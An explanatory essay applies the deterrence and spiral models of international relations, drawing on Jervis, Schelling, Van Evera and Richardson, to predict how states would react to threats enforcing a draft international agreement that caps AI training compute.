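# Deterrence and spiral models for predicting how states respond to AI enforcement threats

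## What are the deterrence and spiral models, and what is an AI enforcement threat?

The deterrence model and the spiral model are two theories from international relations about how a state reacts when other states threaten it. In the deterrence model, conflict arises when others show weakness to a state that wants more, so firm threats restrain that state and concessions embolden it. In the spiral model, conflict arises when others threaten a state that mainly fears for its safety. That state arms itself in response, which leads to further threats. Political scientists developed both theories with war and weapons in mind, but they also bear on the newer question of how governments would react if other governments enforced an international agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

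Suppose that such an agreement exists, and call the states that run it, along with any agency they have set up, the AI regime. The regime's analysts see a member state's data centre drawing far more power than its declared work should need. They suspect a forbidden training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The regime warns the state that it will lose its supply of AI chips unless the run stops. The government may decide that the run is not worth losing the chips and shut it down, as the deterrence model predicts when a threat is firm. Or it may conclude that its rivals want to keep it weak, and respond by moving the work to a site the inspectors do not know about and speeding it up, as the spiral model predicts.

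### Two models, opposite mistakes

The American political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted the two models in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the great danger is that an aggressor will believe the states defending the existing order lack strength or resolve, meaning the willingness to accept losses rather than give way. Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* summarises the argument that defenders must therefore often go to extremes, because the aggressor will take moderation for weakness. Even a trivial concession can do harm because of what the other side learns from it.

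The chapter's spiral model rests on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A government cannot be sure what its neighbour's new weapons are for, so it assumes the worst and buys weapons of its own. Jervis added the psychological point that a government that reads its neighbour's purchases as a sign of aggression does not apply that reasoning to its own, which it knows are defensive. In Jervis's words, deterrence theorists fear that aggressors will "underestimate the resolve of the defenders", while spiral theorists believe that each side will "overestimate the hostility of the other".

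Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), condensed the chapter for his students in a course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. Jervis had written only of "deterrence", but Van Evera called it a model because he thought the ideas Jervis grouped under that word amount to one. In his account, both models explain how wars break out, and in both a government adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the policy to improve the other side's behaviour. The models differ in which policy the government is wrong about.

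In the spiral model, the mistake is to punish the target state. Punishment angers or frightens the target, which then widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force to defend them. The punishing state concludes that its first punishment was too mild and punishes more, so two states with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, the mistake is to appease the target, which believes its own pressure produced the concession and makes new demands because it expects more pressure to produce more concessions.

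Van Evera pointed out that the deterrence model contains another misperception, this one by the target. When the appeasing state finally issues a warning it means to carry out, the target may dismiss it because earlier warnings were not carried out. The target then goes too far and sets off the war that the warning was meant to prevent. An AI regime could create the same problem without deciding to appease anyone. If it let several small breaches pass because each seemed too minor to dispute, states might not believe its first serious threat.

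If the deterrence model is right, threats are safer than concessions and the regime should not yield. If the spiral model is right, the opposite is true and the regime should conciliate.

Neither piece of advice holds everywhere, and Van Evera described four possible situations. In one, either policy works. The state would stop its training run under threat of losing chips, and would also stop in return for, for example, guaranteed access to chips for permitted uses. The regime can then choose the less burdensome policy. In another, threats and offers both make the state behave worse, so the regime has to give up on persuasion and ask whether it can physically prevent the run or can live with it.

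The choice between threats and concessions matters most when one would work and the other would make things worse, which Van Evera thought happened often. If only threats would work, easing inspections after a suspected violation teaches the violator that it can gain by cheating. But cutting off a state's chips can turn a hesitant violator into a determined one if only concessions would have worked.

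A wrong choice is also hard to recognise afterwards. If the regime threatens a suspected state and the state then hides its work, an official who believes in the deterrence model will conclude that the threat was too weak or came too late, and will ask for a stronger one. An official who believes in the spiral model will conclude that the threat caused the hiding, and will recommend the opposite. In Van Evera's account, the first official's inference is the step that keeps a spiral going, though it would be sound under the deterrence model.

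Jervis argued that much of a threat's effect depends on the intentions of the state that receives it. The literature distinguishes two types of state, under various names. A security seeker mainly wants to keep what it has, and would accept limits on AI if it felt safe under them. An expansionist state wants gains beyond its own safety, and would take them if it had little to lose by doing so. Either type might start a forbidden training run.

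### What an AI agreement would limit

Proposals for AI agreements differ in strictness, but they need something that outsiders can count. This is usually compute, the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest text to date, a draft treaty with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The institute's staff define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they expect that building it with present methods would probably end in human extinction. Their draft is therefore at the strict end. It would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as the danger lasts, possibly for decades, under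 a coalition led by the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what a model can do, but they chose to limit how much computation goes into it because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation can be measured, and the hardware is conspicuous because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that those chips require. A regime that watches a few factories can therefore follow most new chips from the day they leave the production line. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's own chip industry is an exception.

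The draft's limits use FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training a new model is forbidden. Several models of 2025 had already passed that mark; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a state must report the run in advance and hand over details of its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must both approve it in writing.
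- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is forbidden.

A separate rule would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared facility open to monitoring. States would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters on their territory.

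The draft also restricts research, which makes it more intrusive than a cap on chips alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train at the start would take only 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years later, and a state could train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore bans work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, with exceptions for narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

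### How a regime would look for violations

Under the draft, the regime must verify where the chips are and what they are doing. It would locate them using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and member states' intelligence services. Inspectors on site would use tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic, and they could rerun a declared computation to check that it matches its description. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips, because training moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. Much of this verification system copies what the International Atomic Energy Agency already does at nuclear sites.

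Undeclared, medium-sized clusters are the weak point. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach the forbidden 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Larger clusters would take proportionally less time, ignoring the losses from linking many chips together. The table below extends their calculation to other cluster sizes and gives their judgement of how easily others could find a cluster of each size.

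| Cluster size (H100 chips or equivalent) | Approximate time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ease of finding it, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | Below this size, possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably within reach of intelligence services |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy; the site and its power use are hard to hide |

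A hidden thousand-chip cluster could thus break the main limit in under two weeks, and its neighbours might never notice. The run would break the limit long before it became catastrophic, because the limit was set below the level at which models were expected to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025. But a regime that waited for proof would often get it only after the run was over. In practice, it would have to decide whether to make a threat based on a suspicion that might be wrong.

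### The range of penalties

An enforcement threat is an announced or implied penalty for breaking the limits of an AI agreement or for refusing to accept them. The definition includes refusal because the draft agreement is meant to bind the whole world and not just its signatories. Scher and colleagues aim their measures against the spread of AI hardware mainly at states that stay outside the agreement. A government that never signed could therefore face an enforcement threat for doing what its own law allows.

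The mildest measures barely resemble penalties. Inspectors can withhold approval for a training run, and the coalition's technical body can order a pause if a model under training shows worrying abilities. Losing access to hardware is more serious. Outsiders trying to buy AI chips or the machines that make them would face a presumption of denial, and one proposal would also bar them from renting chips abroad or using other countries' models over the internet. Other measures are the ordinary instruments of international pressure, such as diplomatic protests, visa bans and economic sanctions.

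At the far end of the range, states would "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work themselves, a phrase broad enough to cover cyberattacks, sabotage and military force. The draft's rules on chips prepare for something similar. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in declared facilities partly so that the coalition could disable them if a member persisted in a violation, and they argue that a credible prospect of this strengthens deterrence. Their list of possible monitoring tools also includes remote switches that would let the coalition's governing council turn off chips whose use it cannot verify. Each member would thus be asked to put its computing capacity where others could see it and shut it down. A government's willingness to do so would depend a good deal on what it believed about the other members.

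States can threaten sabotage without a treaty. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world in which rival states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, much as in the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in that world as high and its stability as ambiguous.

Under the draft's rules, the first evidence of the suspected training run would probably come from a member state's own intelligence service, which would pass it to the technical body. The governing council, initially just the United States and China, could then approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a site that a member is suspected of misusing. Members also commit to a dispute-settlement procedure meant to minimize what the draft calls "Protective Actions." If the violation continued, diplomacy and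 sanctions would follow, and then disruption, depending on how dangerous the project appeared.

The council's initiatives require consensus, so it could act far more easily against a third country than against either of its founding members. If one founding member suspects the other, the draft relies on each country's separate efforts to verify and enforce, so the threat would come from a rival government rather than a common institution.

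The other feature is that the draft's definitions treat any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. This presumption means the regime does not have to prove a project's purpose, which it could seldom do because harmless and dangerous projects use the same chips and much of the same code. The presumption applies whether a state wants to dominate others or fears that others are about to dominate it, and the deterrence and spiral models disagree about which of these motives is at work.

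The draft also contains inducements. Only members may own and make AI chips, and they must do so under supervision. The technical body can grant exemptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars, and can inspect military and intelligence sites less intrusively than others. The regime could therefore offer a suspected violator concessions such as a wider exemption, a less intrusive inspection or a delay before sanctions. These are the "carrots" of Van Evera's handout, and under the deterrence model they carry the danger he described, since a state that wins an exemption by cheating has a reason to cheat again.

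### No agreement yet

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement caps the training of AI models or sets penalties for exceeding a cap. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no political will for their draft agreement, and proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Lawyers and policy specialists are still working on designs. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

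Governments have done less. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the United States planned to press the other G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use his country's coming G20 presidency to win an international AI safety pact, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. As of 4 December this was still only a plan, and it had to overcome American reservations and Chinese ambitions. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the November meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen recorded no specific safety mechanism, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

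Nobody has therefore seen a state respond to an enforcement threat under an AI agreement. Anyone who applies the deterrence or spiral model to such a threat is making a forecast, and must draw evidence from experiments, older disputes over arms and territory, and how governments have reacted to existing pressure over AI.

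## How can a threat restrain a violator?

Under the deterrence model, a government considering whether to break an AI agreement compares what it would gain with what it should expect to lose through punishment. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, divided the expected loss into the severity of the punishment and the probability that the other side will inflict it. An AI regime can punish only the violations it finds, so the probability of punishment for a forbidden training run depends on both the chance of detection and the chance that the regime then carries out its threat.

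### The condition for compliance

On this account, a state complies if:

(chance of detection) × (chance of penalty if detected) × (penalty) > gain from violating

For example, suppose a government values a forbidden training run at 100 and would suffer a loss of 200 if its supply of AI chips were cut off. The government estimates a 0.5 chance of detection and a 0.6 chance that the regime would then cut off the chips. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 × 200 = 60, which is less than 100, so the government violates. If better inspection raises the chance of detection to 0.9, the expected penalty rises to 108 and the government complies, even though the threatened penalty is the same.

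| Illustrative case (gain = 100) | Detection | Penalty carried out | Penalty | Expected penalty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 200 | 60 | Violates |
| Better inspection | 0.9 | 0.6 | 200 | 108 | Complies |
| Certain punishment if detected | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Double penalty | 0.5 | 0.6 | 400 | 120 | Complies |

In this example, even certain punishment does not make up for poor detection. A harsher penalty can, within limits. For a small hidden cluster with a 0.1 chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about 1,667 to deter the violator. A penalty that large might mean military force, which the regime would be less likely to use, so raising the penalty tends to lower the chance that it is imposed.

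The condition also simplifies by assuming that the violator keeps its gain when caught, which is realistic if the regime discovers the run after the model is finished. Deterrence would be easier if the penalty also destroyed the gain, for instance because the regime shut down the run halfway. The state in the first row would then have a 0.7 chance of keeping something worth 100, or 70 on average, against an expected penalty of 60. It would still violate, but only just. A detection chance of 0.56 would be enough to restrain it, compared with 0.84 if it keeps the gain.

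The target regime estimates all these numbers itself and may misjudge them. Jervis gave the example of Theodore Roosevelt, who warned during a conflict in Cuba that he would send troops if the fighting damaged American property. Both Cuban factions thought American intervention would help them, so both began attacking American property. In the 1960s, American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam believable. Jervis thought this was the wrong problem, because the North was willing to fight the threatened war rather than give up reunification. Mistakes can also help the threatener. British analysts in the 1930s overestimated the damage from each ton of German bombs by a factor of 25, and the fear of bombing made their government more cautious.

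The gain from violating depends partly on what the state expects to happen if it complies. Jervis observed that defenders usually picture an adversary tempted by profit, but the adversary may believe it will suffer a grave loss unless it acts. He thought Japan believed this in 1941, as did China when it entered the Korean War in 1950. A government that suspects a rival of secretly training a stronger model will count protection against that rival as part of its gain from violating. If this protection made up 60 of the gain of 100, proof that the rival was complying would reduce the gain to 40, and the original expected penalty of 60 would be enough to deter a violation.

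### Making the penalty believable

Penalties usually hurt those who impose them. Cutting off a large customer costs chipmakers sales, and sabotage invites retaliation. The target knows this and may expect the regime to back down. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who applied game theory to the Cold War, addressed this problem in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that the threatener should put itself in a position from which it cannot easily retreat, and leave the other side the last chance to avoid a conflict. The small Western garrison in Berlin, for example, could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its soldiers would have died in an attack, and their governments would have had to respond.

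An AI regime could do something similar by stopping chip deliveries automatically after an adverse inspection report and resuming them only after a vote. The draft treaty instead requires consensus to impose a penalty, so a violator with an ally on the council might put the chance of a penalty well below 0.6.

Small violations are hard to deter because no single one seems worth punishing. Schelling gave the example of a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then starts wading. A state might similarly exceed a computing limit by a few per cent, blame an accounting error and wait to see what happens. Schelling thought that a threatener who cannot police every small breach may still discourage them by occasionally reacting to one more strongly than expected.

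A threat also needs an assurance, a credible promise that a state that complies will not be punished or exploited. "One more step and I shoot" is no reason to stop if the target expects to be shot anyway. The condition above assumes this promise. Suppose the state facing good inspection thinks it has a 0.1 chance of losing its chips even if it obeys. Its expected loss from complying is then 20, so violating adds only 88 to its expected losses instead of 108. This is less than the gain of 100, so the state violates.

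### How a concession can embolden

The other half of the deterrence model concerns concessions by the regime. Van Evera's handout for MIT OpenCourseWare explains why an expansionist state takes them as weakness. Such a state usually knows its own aims and assumes that others know them too. If the regime eases an inspection, a frightened state might see this as goodwill, but an expansionist state thinks the regime yielded despite knowing its aims, and concludes that the regime is afraid to act.

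In the example, this means the state lowers its estimate of the chance of a penalty. If the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the expected penalty under good inspection falls from 108 to 72, and a state that was complying now violates. The lower estimate also explains the new demands and dismissed warnings that Van Evera described, because the state keeps using 0.4 even when the regime fully intends to act.

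Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 followed much of this pattern. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) recounts that the Argentine foreign minister concluded from British behaviour, from the Suez crisis of 1956 to the recent settlement in Rhodesia, that Britain always made a deal rather than use force. Britain instead sent a task force. But Argentina regarded the islands as an illegitimate British colony, so a government can draw this kind of inference without thinking of itself as an aggressor.

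The handout also warns that a concession is more dangerous when it adds to the target's strength, because the target can then take things it couldn't before. This applies directly to compute, since an exemption that gives a state another 10,000 chips for permitted work also lets it finish a forbidden run sooner.

### Does backing down once ruin credibility?

Schelling thought that a country's threats depend on one another. He argued that the United States had to react in one place so that the Soviet Union would believe it would react in another. He imagined the United States letting the Soviets take California and then trying to convince them that it would fight for Texas. Officials took this reasoning seriously. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, cite a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70 per cent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting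 America's reputation. If Schelling was right, an AI regime that overlooked one violation would weaken all its later threats, including those to states not involved in the first case.

Several political scientists looked for evidence that backing down makes a state's later threats less credible, and did not find it. Jonathan Mercer drew on psychology to argue that people attribute an adversary's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to circumstances. An adversary's retreat is welcome, so it does not create a reputation for weakness, although standing firm can create a reputation for resolve. Daryl Press studied how Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War judged their opponents during crises. He found that they considered the opponent's power and its interests in the dispute, not whether it had backed down before.

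Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo replied that the critics' approach could miss the effects of reputation. A government judges how much an opponent cares about an issue partly by what the opponent did last time, so its estimate of the opponent's "interests" may already reflect reputation. Once a crisis starts, officials are also busy with new information. The Argentines discussed Britain's past retreats before they invaded the Falklands, and a study of the crisis alone would have missed this.

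They therefore examined when disputes begin, using a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. A state that had yielded without fighting was more than twice as likely to be challenged the following year as one that had not yielded for ten years. Countries that had played no part in the earlier dispute were also about 60 per cent more likely to challenge the state that had yielded. A change of leader did not remove the added risk.

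*The Credibility Myth Revisited*, a blog post by one of the critics, objects that the study does not measure reputation. The objection has some force, because the data show that one state yielded and another later challenged it, but not what the challenger believed. Some unmeasured weakness could explain both events. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allowed for military and economic strength and for how often a state got into disputes, and the effect also held when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time.

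Renshon, Dafoe and Huth measured beliefs directly in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*. They described a dispute between two unnamed countries to 1,804 Americans recruited online. Respondents put the chance that one country would stand firm at 35 per cent if it had backed down in its last two disputes, and at 80 per cent if it had stood firm before. In a detailed scenario about Iran's nuclear programme, the figures were 32 and 66 per cent. The result counts against the idea that people ignore past behaviour, though government officials with intelligence reports might give it less weight.

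A retreat can make a state's next threat more believable if other states expect it to be less willing to bluff again. Jervis illustrated this with poker, where a player caught bluffing may be less likely to bluff in the next round because everyone is now watching for it. States can behave this way too. Soon after its defeat in Indochina in 1975, the United States was eager to use force to free the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodia had seized, to show that it would still defend its interests. However, the dispute data suggest that challengers do not usually reason like this.

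Schelling's strong version therefore goes too far, but past retreats do seem to matter. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security (2020)* describes recent books as a step towards agreement on this, with attention to when reputation matters most. It appears to matter more when past and present disputes concern similar issues. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a state that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while backing down over other matters had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect. An AI regime's threats would all concern the same kind of issue. If compute works like territory, other states would give close attention to a breach that the regime let pass, and less to an American retreat in an unrelated trade dispute.

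### Stopping a project that has already started

A regime that publishes its limits and penalties is practising deterrence, which means trying to keep states from starting something. Once a forbidden training run is under way, the regime is attempting compellence, which means trying to make a state stop or undo what it is already doing. This is true even if the regime is enforcing an old rule, because Schelling classed any demand to end a current activity as compellence. He gave several reasons for thinking compellence is harder than deterrence.

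A deterrer can set up its tripwire and wait, but a compeller usually has to act first and then keep up the pressure, at a level it can sustain, until the other side gives in. It also needs a deadline, or the target can keep putting off compliance, and the deadline must leave the target enough time to comply. Setting one would be difficult for AI, because a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips could pass the draft treaty's main limit in about 28 hours, which leaves a government little time to receive an ultimatum, debate it and reply.

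"Do not start" is also a clearer instruction than "stop", which could mean pausing the run, deleting the partly trained model or surrendering the chips. A state that agreed to pause might wonder whether the other demands would follow. Schelling thought this makes assurances harder to give in compellence than in deterrence. A deterrer shows every day that it leaves a compliant state alone, but the target of compellence has to trust the compeller about what will happen after it complies.

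Giving in to a threat can also be embarrassing. A state that closes a data centre after an ultimatum has visibly submitted, which may hurt its government politically at home, whereas a state that never begins a run can say that it never meant to. Schelling saw this problem in the bombing of North Vietnam, which could make the North more willing to comply but also make compliance more embarrassing. He suggested that private or even vague demands are sometimes easier to meet. An AI regime has limited room for such demands because its inspectors must know exactly what a state has agreed to and be able to check it.

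Compellence can succeed when the target depends on the threatener. In 1945, French forces occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and warned that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and it withdrew. Cutting off a state's chip supply would apply similar pressure, but the French army could not do without American supplies. A state in the middle of a training run already has the chips it needs, so losing future deliveries might not hurt it until after the run was finished.

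It is difficult to prove by counting cases that compellence is harder than deterrence. When deterrence works, nothing happens, and nobody can be sure that the threat was the reason.

### Why strong states' threats often fail

The United States has a poor record at compellence despite its power. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain examined 19 cases and judged that 55 per cent of American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards. Reviewing the book in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Todd Sechser of the University of Virginia disputed three of the Cold War successes and wrote that the Cold War rate falls to 27 per cent without them. On his count, about one threat in four succeeded overall, though 19 cases are too few for firm conclusions.

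Chamberlain's explanation is that drones, contractors and allies let the United States use force with so little sacrifice that threatening it no longer demonstrates resolve. Sechser found this odd, because a threat that takes little sacrifice to carry out should be easier to believe. He pointed to Libya in 2011, where President Obama publicly ruled out ground troops, and argued that Muammar Gaddafi understood the limits of American resolve perfectly well. A state facing an AI regime might likewise be certain that sanctions were coming and still expect to outlast them.

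Sechser's own work offers two further explanations. The first is that strong states demand too much. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a crisis as a single demand that the target either accepts or rejects, and rejection leads to a war that harms both sides. The coercer does not know how much the target is willing to suffer. A larger demand gains more if it succeeds, but the target is more likely to refuse it.

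A hypothetical example shows how a coercer's strength can make war more likely. A coercer wants something worth 100 and has a 0.7 chance of winning it in a war. War would also do either 5 or 25 in damage to the target, with equal probability, and only the target knows which. The target will accept any demand up to its expected loss from war, which is 75 if the damage would be 5 and 95 if it would be 25. A demand for 75 is safe, while a demand for 95 has an even chance of causing a war. If war would do 20 in damage to the coercer, the risky demand is worth 72.5 on average, so the coercer prefers the safe one. If the damage would be only 10, the risky demand is worth 77.5, so the coercer prefers that one.

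The Soviet Union made such a gamble in 1939, when Stalin demanded a naval base, islands and border territory from Finland to protect Leningrad. He expected an easy victory if the Finns refused, and he turned down several chances to settle for less. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, although Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first asked for. The model also implies, less obviously, that threats succeed more often against targets that look determined, because coercers then demand less. It leaves out counteroffers, which real negotiations usually allow. Still, it suggests that an AI regime confident of its power might demand the closure of a whole national programme when it could have obtained an end to one training run.

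Sechser's other explanation is that the target wants to protect its reputation. A much stronger state cannot easily promise to stop at one demand, so a weaker state may resist a demand it could otherwise accept, in the hope of discouraging others. This would be a serious problem for an AI regime led by the United States and China. Their power makes the penalty credible, but it also makes it harder for a smaller state to believe that they would demand nothing more once it handed over its chips.

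## How can a threat provoke the arming it was meant to stop?

The compliance condition treats the gain from a forbidden training run as fixed, so the AI regime only has to make the expected penalty larger than that gain. In the spiral model, a threat also raises the gain, because a government that feels threatened places more value on anything that might protect it. That may include the AI model the regime wants it to give up.

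### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced the dilemma to the absence of any authority above states. Without one, no state ever feels entirely safe, so the competition for power has no natural end.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem at about the same time, in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, but he gave more weight to fear than to the lack of a higher authority. He argued that each side is too afraid to recognize the other's peaceful intentions, so two governments that would both prefer peace can end up at war without either being especially wicked.

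Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compared states with householders. A householder can put bars on the windows and avoid dark streets, which inconveniences only criminals. States rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their trade and colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, objected that it could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis agreed that the fleet was anti-British, but he argued that the British often overlooked how their own navy already threatened German colonies and trade.

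A British army memo of 1903 shows how the dilemma looks from inside a government. It concerned a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If both countries built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so its author favoured building. Jervis pointed out that the author never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

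Friendly relations don't remove the problem, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a neighbour that is satisfied now may later want more. A state that depends on foreign supplies also has a defensive reason to seize or replace them. Jervis thought this partly explained Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia. A threat to cut off AI chips could similarly give a government a reason to build its own chip factories, even if it did not object to the limits on training.

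### One spiral, round by round

Suppose the government with the suspicious data centre is a security seeker. It has begun a training run slightly above the limit because it suspects a rival of doing the same, and it would stop if it felt sure the rival was not. The regime warns that chip deliveries will end unless the run stops. The regime's officials consider this a mild step, since a state that complies loses nothing.

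The government also learns from the warning that other countries can take away its computing capacity and are evidently prepared to do so. It still does not know what its rival is training. It stops the run at the declared site, but as insurance it moves 2,000 chips to a site the inspectors do not know about and starts buying more through intermediaries.

A member state's intelligence service discovers the purchases. The regime's officials reason that a state with peaceful aims would have nothing to hide, so the purchases prove that it wanted a dangerous model all along. They cut off all deliveries and hint at sabotage. The government had feared that others wanted it defenceless, and is now certain. It puts air defences around the hidden site and speeds up the work to finish before an attack. When the regime sees the air defences, it begins to plan an attack.

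The spiral depends heavily on officials taking hiding as proof of hostility. In Jervis's account, governments simply assume the worst. Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, criticised this as a logical mistake in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). If a frightened state and an expansionist state would both do the same thing, seeing a state do it should not change an observer's opinion about whether that state is frightened or expansionist.

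Glaser borrowed the missing step from Andrew Kydd's game-theoretic analysis of the spiral model. An observer only has to think the other state might already feel safe to see its arming as a sign of greed, because a state that feels safe has no defensive reason to arm.

The same discovery of hidden work can lead officials to different conclusions, depending on how harmless they believe the regime looks. Suppose they start with even odds that the state is expansionist, and assume that an expansionist state would certainly hide its work. If they think every security seeker would be frightened enough to hide its work too, the discovery leaves the chance that the state is expansionist at 50 per cent. If they think half of security seekers would trust the regime and hide nothing, the chance rises to 67 per cent. If they think every security seeker knows the regime is harmless and so would hide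 nothing, it rises to 100 per cent.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, put this kind of feedback into mathematics. He served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and published his first work on the subject in 1919. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his two equations as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

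- x and y are the arms levels of the two countries, and t is time.
- dx/dt and dy/dt are the speeds at which those levels change. A positive value means that the country is adding arms.
- k and l are the strength of each country's reaction to the other's arms. Richardson called them defence coefficients, and *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes them as mutual fear.
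- a and b are the strength of the brake that each country's own arms put on further arming, through expense and fatigue.
- g and h are the countries' grievances. They are positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one.

The race stops when both speeds are zero, which puts the first country at x = (bg + kh) ÷ (ab − kl). The two countries settle at that point if the brakes outweigh the reactions, meaning that ab exceeds kl. If kl exceeds ab, two countries with grievances go on arming without limit.

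The table shows two identical countries that start with no arms, with a = b = 1 and g = h = 1. Time is in years.

| Reaction (k = l) | ab | kl | Arms of each after 10 years | After 20 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.21 | 17.2 | 63.9 | Never |

Grievance alone would lead each country to hold 1 unit of arms. If each country also adds 0.5 units for every unit the other holds, it adds 0.5 in response to the other's first unit, then 0.25 in response to the other's extra 0.5, and so on. The additions shrink, and each country's total approaches 2. With a reaction of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the additions shrink more slowly and the total approaches 5. With a reaction of 1.1, each addition is larger than the last.

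Two results bear on agreements to limit arms or AI. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explains that disarmament does not last if the grievances remain, because with x and y at zero both countries immediately start to arm again. Contented countries can race too. If g and h are both −1 in the example and reactions are 1.1, the threshold is 10. Below it, arms dwindle, but if a scare pushes both countries from 9 to 11, they arm without limit even though neither had a complaint. Richardson suspected that this was common, and that observers mistook much defensiveness for aggression.

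Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, with yearly increases of 5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3 million. When he plotted each increase against the level of spending at the time, the points lay almost on a straight line, as his model predicts. Each additional £100 million of spending went with a yearly increase about £73 million larger. He treated trade as the opposite of arms and estimated that the goodwill between the alliances would have offset about £195 million of defence spending, slightly less than they were already spending in 1909.

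The fit is striking, but it rests on four data points, and other causes would produce the same curve. Smith notes that budgets can grow exponentially because of pressure from each country's own arms industry, with no reaction to the rival, or because both countries are responding to a third. Most surveys of later research find only limited evidence of a stable relationship of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

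The equations also leave out negotiation, limits on money and the decision to go to war. Richardson wrote that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They assume that k and l are positive, so more arms on one side always produce more on the other, and a country can never give way to a stronger opponent. The equations therefore show how a spiral would work but are not evidence against deterrence. Arms races also do not reliably end in war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) links the danger to rivalry, to whether attack or defence has the advantage, and to whether the two sides are reacting to each other or modernising at the same time for separate reasons.

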